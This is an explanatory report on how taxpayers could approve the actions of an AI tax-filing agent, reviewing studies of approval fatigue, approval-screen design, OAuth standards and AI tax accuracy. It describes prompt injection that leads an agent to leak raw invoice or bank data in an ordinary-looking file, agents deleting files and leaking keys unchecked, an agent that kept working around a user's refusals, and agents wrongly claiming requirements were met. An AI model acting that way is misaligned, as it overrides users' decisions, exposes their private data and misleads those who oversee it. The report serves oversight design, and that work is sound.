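If only the company holds the approval record, others have to trust the company to be honest about it. Kodathala and colleagues examined the software that runs ten kinds of agent and, by their reading, none of it produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. In their design, the user's phone signs the hash with a passkey, a secret key stored on the device. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the company can't forge it without the secret key.

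The phone signs the hash but doesn't independently display the return, so the taxpayer sees whatever the company's page or app shows. A dishonest company could show one return and send the phone the hash of a different one to sign.

### When one figure changes after approval

Suppose the taxpayer approves the return at 8 pm. At 8:01, before submitting it, the agent finds a £120 receipt for printer ink and prepares to add it to the expenses.

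| | Approved return | Changed return |
|---|---|---|
| Expenses | £2,350 | £2,470 |
| Freelance profit | £9,650 | £9,530 |
| Hash (shortened and invented) | 9f2c...e41b | 47d0...b83a |
| Result | The service can file it | The service refuses it |

The agent can't edit the stored copy, so it has to create a new version. The program tries to submit this version with the 8 pm token, but the hashes don't match and the service rejects it. The taxpayer can then approve the new version or file the old one. Deducting the ink saves £24 in tax at a 20% rate.

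The same check would stop a hijacked agent from changing the bank account for a refund. It also catches changes that look trivial, because the service compares the whole return instead of selected fields.

This strictness can be annoying because even correcting a typo in an address requires a new approval. The rules for US Form 8879 are looser and let a tax firm make small changes to income and tax after the taxpayer signs. A company could bind the approval only to the main figures and the refund account, but the agent could then change the other entries without asking. Taxpayers file only one return a year, so binding the approval to the whole return is the better choice. The company can avoid many repeat requests by checking the arithmetic and the format before it asks the taxpayer to approve the return.

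The hash covers all 18 of the agent's entries, so binding the return adds no prompts for them.

### What binding can't do

A bound approval proves what the taxpayer approved, but it doesn't prove that they understood it. If the return omits a £3,000 client payment and the taxpayer doesn't notice, the hash still matches and the service files the wrong return.

Binding also doesn't prevent approval by a thief who can unlock the taxpayer's phone and pass the identity check. It doesn't restrict actions that need no approval, either. If the agent's token allows it to read a year of statements, binding the approval to one submission won't stop it from reading every page.

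### The cost of stronger approvals

Taxpayers who are already at a computer have to pick up a phone, open a notice and prove their identity. This is a small burden for one return a year. It is harder for people who share a phone, have just lost theirs or find a small screen difficult to read, so the company needs to offer another way to approve that doesn't go through the agent.

Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable benefit from approving actions on a second device, such as a phone, over a trusted prompt on the agent's own computer. Their experiments used scripted attacks, with simulated people and language models as approvers, so they don't show how real users behave. The researchers acknowledge that a prompt on the same computer is no longer an independent check if an attacker controls that computer. Using a phone to approve the submission of a return is therefore still worthwhile,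 unless the agent runs on the phone too.

Delay is a bigger problem. If the agent asks for approval late on 30 January and the taxpayer doesn't see the request for two days, the return is late and HMRC charges £100. Some people will abandon the task. The closest comparison is the loss of open banking customers when they had to log in to their bank again every 90 days. Some of those customers had already stopped using the service, so the comparison is a poor guide to how many people would abandon a nearly finished tax return.

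Rich authorisation requests also require a lot of integration work from companies. For each service that accepts them, someone has to define and publish the object types, decide how to show them to users and make the service enforce them. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, points out that the 2023 standard gives software no common way to discover what an object type requires, so companies rely on separate agreements. A tax company that connects to 20 banks might have to handle 20 slightly different objects. Zehavi's draft proposes a way to publish these requirements and to tell software which details are missing from a request.

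### How far the standards had come by late 2026

By late 2026, the two main components were finished standards, but the standards designed for agents were still drafts.

| Specification | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CIBA | Ask the user on their own device | Final since September 2021 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Describe exactly what a token permits | IETF proposed standard since May 2023 |
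| Access Request and Approval Profile | Obtain a missing approval, then check the rules again | OpenID Foundation working group draft, June 2026 |
| Transaction Authorization Challenge | Let the service demand approval for one action | Individual draft, June 2026 |

A "proposed standard" has passed the IETF's review, but anyone can submit an individual draft. The OpenID Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes identity standards, also has a version of CIBA for financial services. That version, the *Financial-grade API*, covers cases such as a driver approving a payment at a petrol station.

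*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) proposes the design closest to what a tax return needs. If HMRC adopted it, the agent would first try to submit the return with its ordinary token. HMRC would refuse and send back a signed description of the submission. The agent would pass this description unchanged to an authorisation server, which would show it to the taxpayer. If the taxpayer approved, the server would issue a short-lived token for that submission alone, and the agent would use it to resubmit the return.

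This proposal would improve on the CIBA design because HMRC itself would describe the action and check the approval. With CIBA, the tax company does both, and HMRC has to trust it. A confirmation inside the company's own software gives HMRC no evidence that it can check. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, calls the proposal an early draft that he is watching closely. The June version expires on 27 December 2026 unless a newer version replaces it. DeCock's employer, the identity software company Duende, was still considering in August whether to support Rich Authorization Requests, which the proposal requires.

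The OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) covers actions that the rules don't allow yet but would allow after approval. In its example, an agent tries to pay a supplier more than a set limit, and a manager has to agree. Even after the manager approves, the system must treat the refusal as final until it has checked the rules again. This second check would help if a taxpayer approved a return in the evening and withdrew the agent's authority overnight.

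In June, the foundation approved a second working group draft, for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The draft would let a tool specify which authorisation checks a call requires. The Bengaluru slides still left open whether CIBA should become part of MCP.

Other proposals overlap with these. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines existing OAuth extensions and includes evidence of the user's consent. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a separate protocol for agents. That draft reached version 11 in September but remained an individual submission. DeCock cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts before the IETF's OAuth group alone. A tax company can already use CIBA and Rich Authorization Requests between its own servers, but building a product around any one of the drafts would be risky.

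## How repeated prompts affect attention

Whether taxpayers read a return before they approve it depends partly on how many other prompts they answered first.

Friction is the time approvals take, the interruptions they cause and the tasks users abandon because of them. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as a person answers many similar prompts. Researchers can measure it by planting bad requests at different points in a session and recording the share that people approve, called the unsafe approval rate. If this rate rises as the session goes on, people are getting worse at catching bad requests.

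### The cost of answering

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a scripted AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The 34 who had to approve or refuse each of its 18 actions averaged 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action. At that pace, 55 prompts would take the taxpayer a little over seven minutes.

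Seven minutes a year isn't much, but the taxpayer would have to stay at the computer the whole time the agent worked. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about the same problem, and one complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Prompts also lead people to refuse actions they need. Yan's 34 participants refused about 6% of the actions that their task required. At that rate, the taxpayer would wrongly refuse about three of the 55 calls. If one of those calls was to read a month's bank statement, the return could be missing income.

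*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that approving actions as they come up puts the heaviest mental burden on users, yet 15 of the 21 systems it reviewed work this way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says that users must supervise the agent while pursuing their own goal, and criticises AI companies for overlooking how people behave when they supervise for long periods.

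Repeated prompts were a problem before AI agents. Salerno and colleagues cite studies which found that people paid limited attention to Android permission requests and that repeated security warnings reduced attention. Research on browser warnings found that a warning's appearance affects how people respond. Yan cites work from 2008 on how long it would take people to read privacy notices.

### What approval rates can't show

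Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026). In March, Anthropic had put the figure at 93%. The company acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve them without reading.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers have stopped paying attention, because a careful reviewer also approves nearly everything when nearly everything is safe. If one of a tax agent's 55 calls is bad, a reviewer who catches it and approves the rest still has an approval rate of 98%.

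| Reviewer | Safe calls approved | Bad call | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt | 54 of 54 | Refused | 98% |
| Clicks "allow" every time | 54 of 54 | Approved | 100% |
| Refuses a few calls at random | 49 of 54 | Approved | 91% |

The third reviewer has the lowest approval rate but gives no more protection than the second.

A rising approval rate is also hard to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 programmers through 11,429 reviews of code from AI agents. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers weren't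 simply becoming more lenient.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. The reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was reliable, a growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval, or they may have started approving out of habit. The researchers favour habit, because the people who approved more tended to comment less. This is weak evidence, since better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. The researchers acknowledge that they did not directly measure the code's quality, and that approving more of it would be rational if it had improved.

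### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August post also describes a controlled study, which avoids this problem because the researchers knew which request was bad. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

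Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the unsafe command, and the rest approved it. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

The fall from 17% to 5% is steep, but the starting rate is more worrying because it means that about five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command even early in a session. If they had stayed that alert throughout, they would still have approved most of the dangerous commands, so approval fatigue explains only part of the failure. Some testers may never have read the prompts closely, and others may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage.

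The overall result of 13.6% is more certain than the decline. With 1,053 testers, its margin of error is only about two percentage points either way. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people rather than tracking the same people over time. Anthropic didn't report how many testers saw the command after 50 prompts, or whether its timing was random. If people who clicked quickly got through more prompts, the late group may have contained more careless people from the start.

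### Whether the result applies to taxpayers

Anthropic sells the automated alternative that the study favours, and published the study in a post announcing that this alternative would become the default on most plans. The figures may still be right, but confirming them would require an independent replication. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2026) accepts that people stop paying attention to constant prompts, but asks for more independent confirmation that the automated reviewer protects against prompt injection.

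The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. A taxpayer who could lose a refund or face a penalty has more reason to read the prompts. But people hired for a coding study are probably better at recognising a dangerous command than most taxpayers are at recognising a wrong tax entry. The planted command was also clearly dangerous, which made it easier to spot than a false £400 expense that looks much like a real one.

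In an update on 22 October, Anthropic said that automated review would also become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. People use these apps for much more than programming, but the company notes that the post's data cover only Claude Code.

### A test with bank transactions

Yan's study is the independent test closest to a taxpayer's situation, because the participants didn't work in software and one of the requests involved financial data. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions were overreach. Thirty-four people reviewed every action, and the table shows how many of them approved each of those seven.

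| Action outside the task | Approved by |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 |

Overall, these participants blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Many of them probably saw the call to the airport as helpful, and excluding it raises the figure to about 68%. But more than a third let the assistant read bank transactions that the task didn't require.

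Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, possibly for several reasons. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. More than a third of the requests were bad, which regularly reminded participants to stay alert, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command. Yan also asked participants before the task which kinds of action they would allow, which may have made them more suspicious. A real taxpayer might see hundreds of harmless prompts before a bad one, which is closer to what Anthropic's testers experienced.

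The study doesn't confirm the decline over a long session. It had only 18 actions, and Yan deliberately spread the overreach through the day. It also didn't use a real bank account.

As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have independently repeated Anthropic's test of long sessions, or run a similar test on people handling their own financial records. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested different approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, but each made only 12 decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) only simulates a reviewer who gets tired, and it calls a study of real reviewers the obvious next step.

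### Why people reject plans more often

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, and takes this as a sign that people review plans more critically.

Users seem to engage with plans, since someone who clicked "approve" out of habit wouldn't reject four in ten. But that doesn't mean they catch dangerous plans. A programmer may reject a plan because they prefer another method, have changed their mind or forgot to mention something. Rejecting it takes little effort, because the agent can write a new one. The rejection rate therefore doesn't establish that people judge large decisions better than small ones, or that a tax agent should ask about the whole job instead of each call.

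A taxpayer might reject a plan because it leaves out their train fares, without noticing that it also has the agent log in to their employer's payroll site. To find out whether people review plans more safely than single commands, researchers would have to plant a dangerous step in some plans and count how many people object, as Anthropic did with commands.

Approving a plan also can't replace approving the finished return, because the figures don't exist yet.

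### Turning the prompts off

Many users deal with friction by getting rid of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% of these rules allow any command, and another 43% allow programs that can run almost any code. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

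Users who stop approving each step aren't always being careless. An Anthropic study from February found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and that this share grew with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Some of them may have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble.

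Watching the agent could work for the 18 entries in the draft return, because the taxpayer can still correct them. It would not work for sending bank statements to a stranger, because nobody can undo that.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows the harm agents can do when nobody checks their actions. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent run without asking for approval.) The paper analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of them, an agent had done confirmed harm, such as deleting a project or leaking a password. The rest described a demonstrated attack or a flaw that could lead to one.

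Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, including a few of those 80, the user got a prompt that didn't make the command's effects clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in the script. An alert person could make that kind of error on the first prompt of the day, so fatigue isn't to blame for it.

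In 40% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user had recovered the data, the loss was permanent. Most users noticed the damage at once, but about one in ten found out later, and in 8% of cases the user never knew. In most of that last group, an agent had leaked passwords or keys, which is similar to a tax agent sending bank statements to a thief.

These reports can't show how often agents cause harm, because people rarely report a session in which nothing went wrong. They also can't prove that fatigue led people to turn off the prompts, since some may have wanted speed from the start. Weak safeguards in the agents' software contributed to 218 cases, more than twice as many as user review did, so it is unfair to blame users for most of the damage.

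### What practitioners report about themselves

After their interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests. Participants could choose more than one answer.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

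Because people tend to overrate how careful they are, Salerno and colleagues suspect that the share who have become less careful is higher than the survey found. The participants were also volunteers, many from online communities, so they may have had stronger opinions about permissions than most users.

In the interviews, one practitioner worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another said he had three hours to deliver some work and wouldn't read anything. A taxpayer filing on the evening of 31 January would be under the same kind of pressure.

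A third interviewee refused several requests. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and he thought it had found a way around his refusals. People have less reason to read an agent's requests if refusing them doesn't seem to change what it does.

Salerno and colleagues warn companies against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect tiredness or a deadline. If the tax agent's company took 24 approvals for bank statements as proof that the taxpayer didn't mind sharing financial data, it might stop asking about new accounts and treat even careless approvals as permanent permission.

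### Submission as the 55th prompt

If the agent asked for approval before every call, submitting the tax return would be the 55th prompt. Anthropic's testers were refusing only about 5% of dangerous commands before they had seen that many prompts. The taxpayer would probably be least attentive when deciding whether to submit, which is the most serious decision in the process.

The earlier prompts wouldn't give much protection either. The 24 requests for bank statements would differ only in the account and the month. If a hijacked agent added a request for statements from an account the taxpayer had never mentioned, the prompt would look almost the same as the others.

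The 5% figure may not apply to tax filing, because a prompt to file a return looks different from a prompt to fetch a statement and might get the taxpayer's attention again. In Salerno's survey, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. But the command in Anthropic's study was clearly dangerous, and most testers still approved it. An unusual request probably draws less attention if it appears in the same box, with the same button, as the 54 requests before it.

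Waiting until the next day to review the agent's finished draft might also help the taxpayer. None of these studies tested whether a night's rest restores attention, but the wait would at least separate the submission from the run of routine prompts.

Cutting the number of prompts would help more reliably. If the taxpayer consented to the use of the bank accounts and pay records and then approved only the submission, the submission would be the third or fourth request instead of the 55th. At the early-session rate in Anthropic's study, about 17 in 100 people would refuse a bad submission instead of about 5. The other 83 would still approve it, so the screen also has to make the problem easier to see.

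## What the approval screen must show

People can read an approval prompt carefully and still approve something they had forbidden, because the prompt may leave out the fact that would make them refuse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives an example from accounting. A user tells an agent to check suppliers' invoices against the accounts and to give the outside auditor only the totals. The agent reads a supplier's note that contains hidden instructions, and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the user sees no reason to refuse.

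The researchers call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the pending action to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to someone the user has ruled out, is visible in the request itself. A prompt that shows the true recipient would expose that transfer, but it would not have helped with report.csv.

### The same problem in a tax return

Suppose the taxpayer wants an adviser to review the draft return and tells the agent, "Send my adviser the totals, but not my bank statements." The agent puts the totals on the first sheet of a spreadsheet and copies all 24 statements onto the sheets behind it. It then asks to upload the spreadsheet, workings_2025-26.xlsx, to the adviser's website.

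The adviser is the right one, and the taxpayer did ask for an upload. Even without an attacker, an overeager agent might add the statements because advisers often want evidence.

The earlier safeguards don't catch this. The bank's token allowed the agent to read the statements, and tying the approval to one exact file would only ensure that the adviser received the file with the statements in it.

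### Four principles

The researchers designed the Cumulative Consent Ledger, a screen for such cases. The table shows how its four principles apply to the upload.

| Principle | What the taxpayer would see |
|---|---|
| Restate the user's intent | "You said on 8 January: 'Send my adviser the totals, but not my bank statements.'" |
| Bind to the exact action | "Upload workings_2025-26.xlsx to your tax adviser", taken from a trusted record of the call instead of the agent's description |
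| Compose the consequence | "This file contains every transaction from 24 bank statements. Uploading it would give them to your adviser." |
| Keep every claim checkable | A link to the step at which the agent copied the statements, and a note of anything the record doesn't cover |

Restating the user's words matters more for a tax return than for most jobs, because months can pass between the instruction and the upload.

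The researchers' screen describes the effect of an action without calling it a violation. They left out any verdict so that their study would compare screens containing the same facts. A tax company doesn't need to do this, and could add "This appears to go against your instruction" above the buttons. Its screen should also offer a useful third choice besides "allow" and "refuse", which in this case is "Send the totals sheet only".

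### How people did with four screens

The researchers tested the design on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, 20 for each of four screens. Each person decided whether to approve 12 actions proposed by an agent, six of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
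|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consent Ledger, with the same facts organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

About three quarters of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more facts. Reorganising those facts reduced unsafe approvals by a further 8.3 percentage points, or 7.9 after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the type and length of the task. The 95% interval around the adjusted figure runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the Ledger may be much better than the log, but it could also be no better or slightly worse. The researchers also didn't preregister the study, meaning they didn't publish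 their analysis plan before seeing the data.

The better-informed groups also refused more legitimate requests. People refused about one in 12 with the short description and about one in seven with the Ledger. A taxpayer who does this might stop the agent from sending a file that the adviser needs.

The Ledger didn't help with violations that depended on several steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with the Ledger and seven of 30 with the log. The researchers suspect that one sentence is too short to describe a path through several files. In the tax example, the agent might copy the statements into a transaction list, put the list into a spreadsheet and then pack the spreadsheet into a zip file for the adviser. A screen could show that path as a row of four file names followed by the adviser's name. Nobody has tested whether this would work better.

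Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Real taxpayers would see very few unsafe requests, and attention declines over a run of harmless prompts, so they might well approve a larger share of the unsafe ones.

A detailed screen is also too slow to use for every approval. At 33.2 seconds each, 55 approvals would take about half an hour, while four would take a little over two minutes.

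### Working out the consequence

Participants in the study saw correct statements of the consequence, but a real product has to work out the consequence itself. The researchers built a monitor that records the agent's calls and their effects, and tracks which files the agent made from which others. A new file inherits the history of everything the agent read to make it. This cautious rule keeps sensitive sources from dropping out of the record.

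History alone isn't enough, because a sheet of totals and a sheet of copied transactions both come from the 24 statements. The monitor must also distinguish adding up the transactions from copying them. If the record is incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe.

In a test on 120 violations, the monitor flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions. When the monitor could block actions by itself, one agent did something unauthorised in six of 120 malicious runs, down from 52. The agent also completed 100 legitimate tasks, down from 104.

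These results come from scripted attacks on small language models, and they assume a complete record. With part of the record removed, the monitor caught 51 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69. An agent that works in a browser would probably leave gaps in its record, since a recorded click on "Attach" doesn't show what is in the file.

When the monitor misses something, the screen may mislead the taxpayer. If it wrongly shows that the spreadsheet contains only totals, a careful person would have good reason to approve. The researchers didn't test how people respond to wrong summaries, and they call this a necessary next study.

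### False confidence

A clearer screen can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review the work of an agent that operates a browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only half of those participants noticed the estimate. A tax agent that can't find a receipt might also estimate the expense.

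The researchers then compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between the summaries, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

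In the last study, participants used a full screen built around the checklist. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the evidence. Participants who found an error took about 230 seconds with this screen, compared with 271 seconds with the agent's ordinary log. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% with the screen and 73% with the log. But among people who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence was higher with the screen, at 4.82 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.64.

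Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement still got a tick when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Participants also tended to check the parts where an error would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. The study had so few participants that the true rise in confidence could be much smaller than the one measured, but designers should still take it as a warning.

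*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a similar pattern among 36 programmers. The programmers used a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes introduced a silent defect that passed the available checks. They readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, in many cases because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem.

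If a tax return leaves out a client payment, the totals still add up, every box is in the right format and HMRC's computers accept the return. A green banner that reads "No errors found" would be true of the checks the software ran, but it would mislead the taxpayer into thinking the return is complete. Better wording would be "The totals add up. We can't tell whether all your income is here."

### How accurate AI is on tax returns

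Taxpayers need to check an agent's work more closely the more often it is wrong. In March 2026, The New York Times gave four chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) eight fictional US tax cases from a tax-filing company's training materials. The chatbots missed the correct refund or tax due by more than $2,000 on average, according to *A word to the wise* (2026), The Star's syndicated version of the article. They did better when the newspaper used the most advanced models and first sorted all the information by tax form, which few taxpayers would know how to do.

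A newer test, *TaxLab*, has better results. It comes from DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, and covers nine models and 55 invented taxpayers for the 2025 tax year. The agent fills in a US return and has to ask a simulated taxpayer for missing facts. Claude Opus 5.5 most often got every key field right, in 64.0% of cases. Claude Fable 5.1 most often got the final result right, in 81.8% of cases.

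A correct total doesn't prove that the return is correct. No model got every key field right in more than 64.0% of cases, so Fable 5.1 must have reached the right result with a key field wrong in at least 18% of cases.

Wrong totals are also hard to trace, because an early mistake carries through to everything calculated from it. In *Realm*, a benchmark from the AI company micro1, three models available in April passed about 50% of the checks on figures copied from documents, 40% on intermediate sums and 23% on final amounts such as the refund. A taxpayer who sees an odd total needs a way to trace it to the source document.

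Models have probably improved quickly. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), models tested in mid-2025 calculated fewer than a third of the simplified US returns correctly, even though they received all the taxpayer's information at the start. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, and none of them covers UK returns. DAPLab also reports that the stronger models' remaining errors cluster in a few areas. Claude Opus 5.5 made errors on the medical and dental deduction at 5.2 times its average rate. A company that knows where its agent tends to fail could flag those entries even when the agent gives no sign of uncertainty.

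Omissions need particular attention. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, updated in September, the best model scored 77.6% on US tax questions with partial credit, but only 49.2% of its answers were fully right. The typical answer earned most of the marks but left out something essential. Most were corporate research questions, which are very different from an employee's tax return, but a missing item is just as hard to see on a return as in a memo.

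### What a taxpayer can check

The questions on a good approval screen are about things in taxpayers' own lives that no agent can look up, rather than tax law, which most taxpayers know little about.

| Question | Who can best answer it |
|---|---|
| Are all my clients here? | The taxpayer, from a list of payments counted and left out |
| Was this purchase for work? | The taxpayer, from the date, shop and amount |
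| Is this my bank account? | The taxpayer |
| Does the pay figure match the P60? | An ordinary program, or the taxpayer |
| Do the totals add up? | An ordinary program |
| Does the law allow this expense? | A tax professional |
| Has the agent missed a relief I could claim? | A tax professional, after asking about the taxpayer's circumstances |

PYMNTS describes a client who got into trouble with the IRS after an AI tool wrongly advised that cryptocurrency income below $3,000 didn't need reporting. If an agent had prepared the return on that advice, the approval screen would have shown no cryptocurrency income, as the client expected. Asking "Did you sell any cryptocurrency this year?" might have caught the error, while a general question such as "Is everything correct?" would not have.

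Some people ask a second chatbot to check the first, but matching answers can still be wrong. The personal finance blog The Finance Buff sent one tax question to the free versions of four chatbots. Claude, Gemini and Grok all answered $1,910, and ChatGPT answered $325, but the correct figure was $1,640. The chatbots had trouble with a new rule that lets people who take the standard deduction also deduct some charitable gifts. Chatbots that have learned the same outdated rule will make the same mistake, though a single question can't show how often this happens.

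Salerno and colleagues found that users care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. To tell users whether they can undo an action, the screen for a tax return can show "You can correct this return until 31 January 2028." The screen for the upload should warn that the taxpayer can't take the file back.

The research institute Data & Society (2026) argues that to oversee a system effectively, people must know what it can do, see what it does, control its behaviour and be able to intervene in time. Otherwise, users risk becoming "liability sponges", who take the blame for a system they could not really supervise. A screen that asks the taxpayer to confirm that 18 entries comply with tax law would put them in this position. The taxpayer is legally responsible for the return whatever the screen asks, but the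 company can at least ask questions that the taxpayer can answer.

### Review by a professional

A professional can check the law as well as the facts, and some tools for professionals make this easier. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes Tax AI, which OpenAI and Thrive Holdings built for a network of more than 30 US accounting firms. The accountant uploads the client's documents, and the agent drafts the return. For rental income, the system cites the place in the client's documents where it found each figure. The accountant then corrects the figures and approves the filing, and the system records what the agent proposed, what the accountant changed and what was filed.

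Citations to the underlying transactions make a figure easier to check. Someone who sees only "£2,350" has to remember a year of purchases to check it, but someone who can open the 31 transactions behind it only has to look for one that doesn't belong. Citations don't help people notice omitted figures, because an omitted figure has no citation.

The system processed 7,000 returns in its first season. The companies report that it drafted returns with "up to 97% accuracy" and saved accountants about a third of their preparation time. At launch, 25% of returns had at least 75% of their fields correct, and within six weeks 86% did. A return can meet that standard with a quarter of its fields wrong, so the accountants still had many fields to correct.

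The companies measure accuracy by comparing the agent's draft with the return that the accountant filed, so a wrong figure that the accountant overlooks counts as correct. Careless reviewers would therefore make the agent look more accurate. Srinivasan and colleagues also mention a senior accountant who cut her tax preparation from 180 hours to 15 and used part of the time she saved to take clients through their returns by phone. Those calls may be a better check than the hours they replaced, since the client can notice missing income and the accountant knows the law.

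Expertise also affects how people respond to warnings. In a study of accountants reported by Stanford's business school, senior staff stepped in when the AI system's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when the system flagged it as uncertain. Most taxpayers know less about accounting than a junior accountant does, so marking an entry "uncertain" may not help them much unless the screen also shows a question they can answer.

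Professional reviewers can be careless too, especially if one person signs off hundreds of returns a day. The taxpayer in the running case, who has one job and straightforward freelance work, could sensibly check the payments and purchases personally and pay an adviser to review anything that depends on the law.

### Sample screens for bank and pay data

The table gives wording for the two permissions to read, which can share a page.

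| Part of the screen | Bank statements | Employer income |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | "You asked us to prepare your 2025/26 tax return." | "You asked us to prepare your 2025/26 tax return." |
| The exact action | "Read all transactions from 6 April 2025 to 5 April 2026 in the accounts you choose." | "Read the P60 you upload." |
| The consequence | "This shows who paid you and what you bought, including medical and other private payments." | "This shows your employer, your pay and the tax taken from it." |
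| Who receives the data | "[Tax company] and [model provider]." | "[Tax company] and [model provider]. We remove your National Insurance number before the AI model reads the P60." |
| What the user can undo | "You can cancel access at any time. This won't delete copies we already have." | "You can ask us to delete the P60. We may have to keep some records by law." |
| Choices | "Choose accounts", "Upload statements instead", "Don't share" | "Upload P60", "Type in the figures", "Don't share" |

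The approval screen should include the line about medical payments because that consequence matters most to many customers. The line will put some people off, and a company may be tempted to leave it out, but those who object can still upload selected statements or type in the figures.

### A sample submission screen

The submission screen needs more detail because the taxpayer is making a declaration. The figures below are invented, except for the freelance figures, which come from the running case.

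| Your 2025/26 return | This year | Last year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay before tax | £31,000 | £29,800 | P60 |
| Tax taken from pay | £3,686 | £3,446 | P60 |
| Freelance income | £12,000 | £11,400 | 9 payments |
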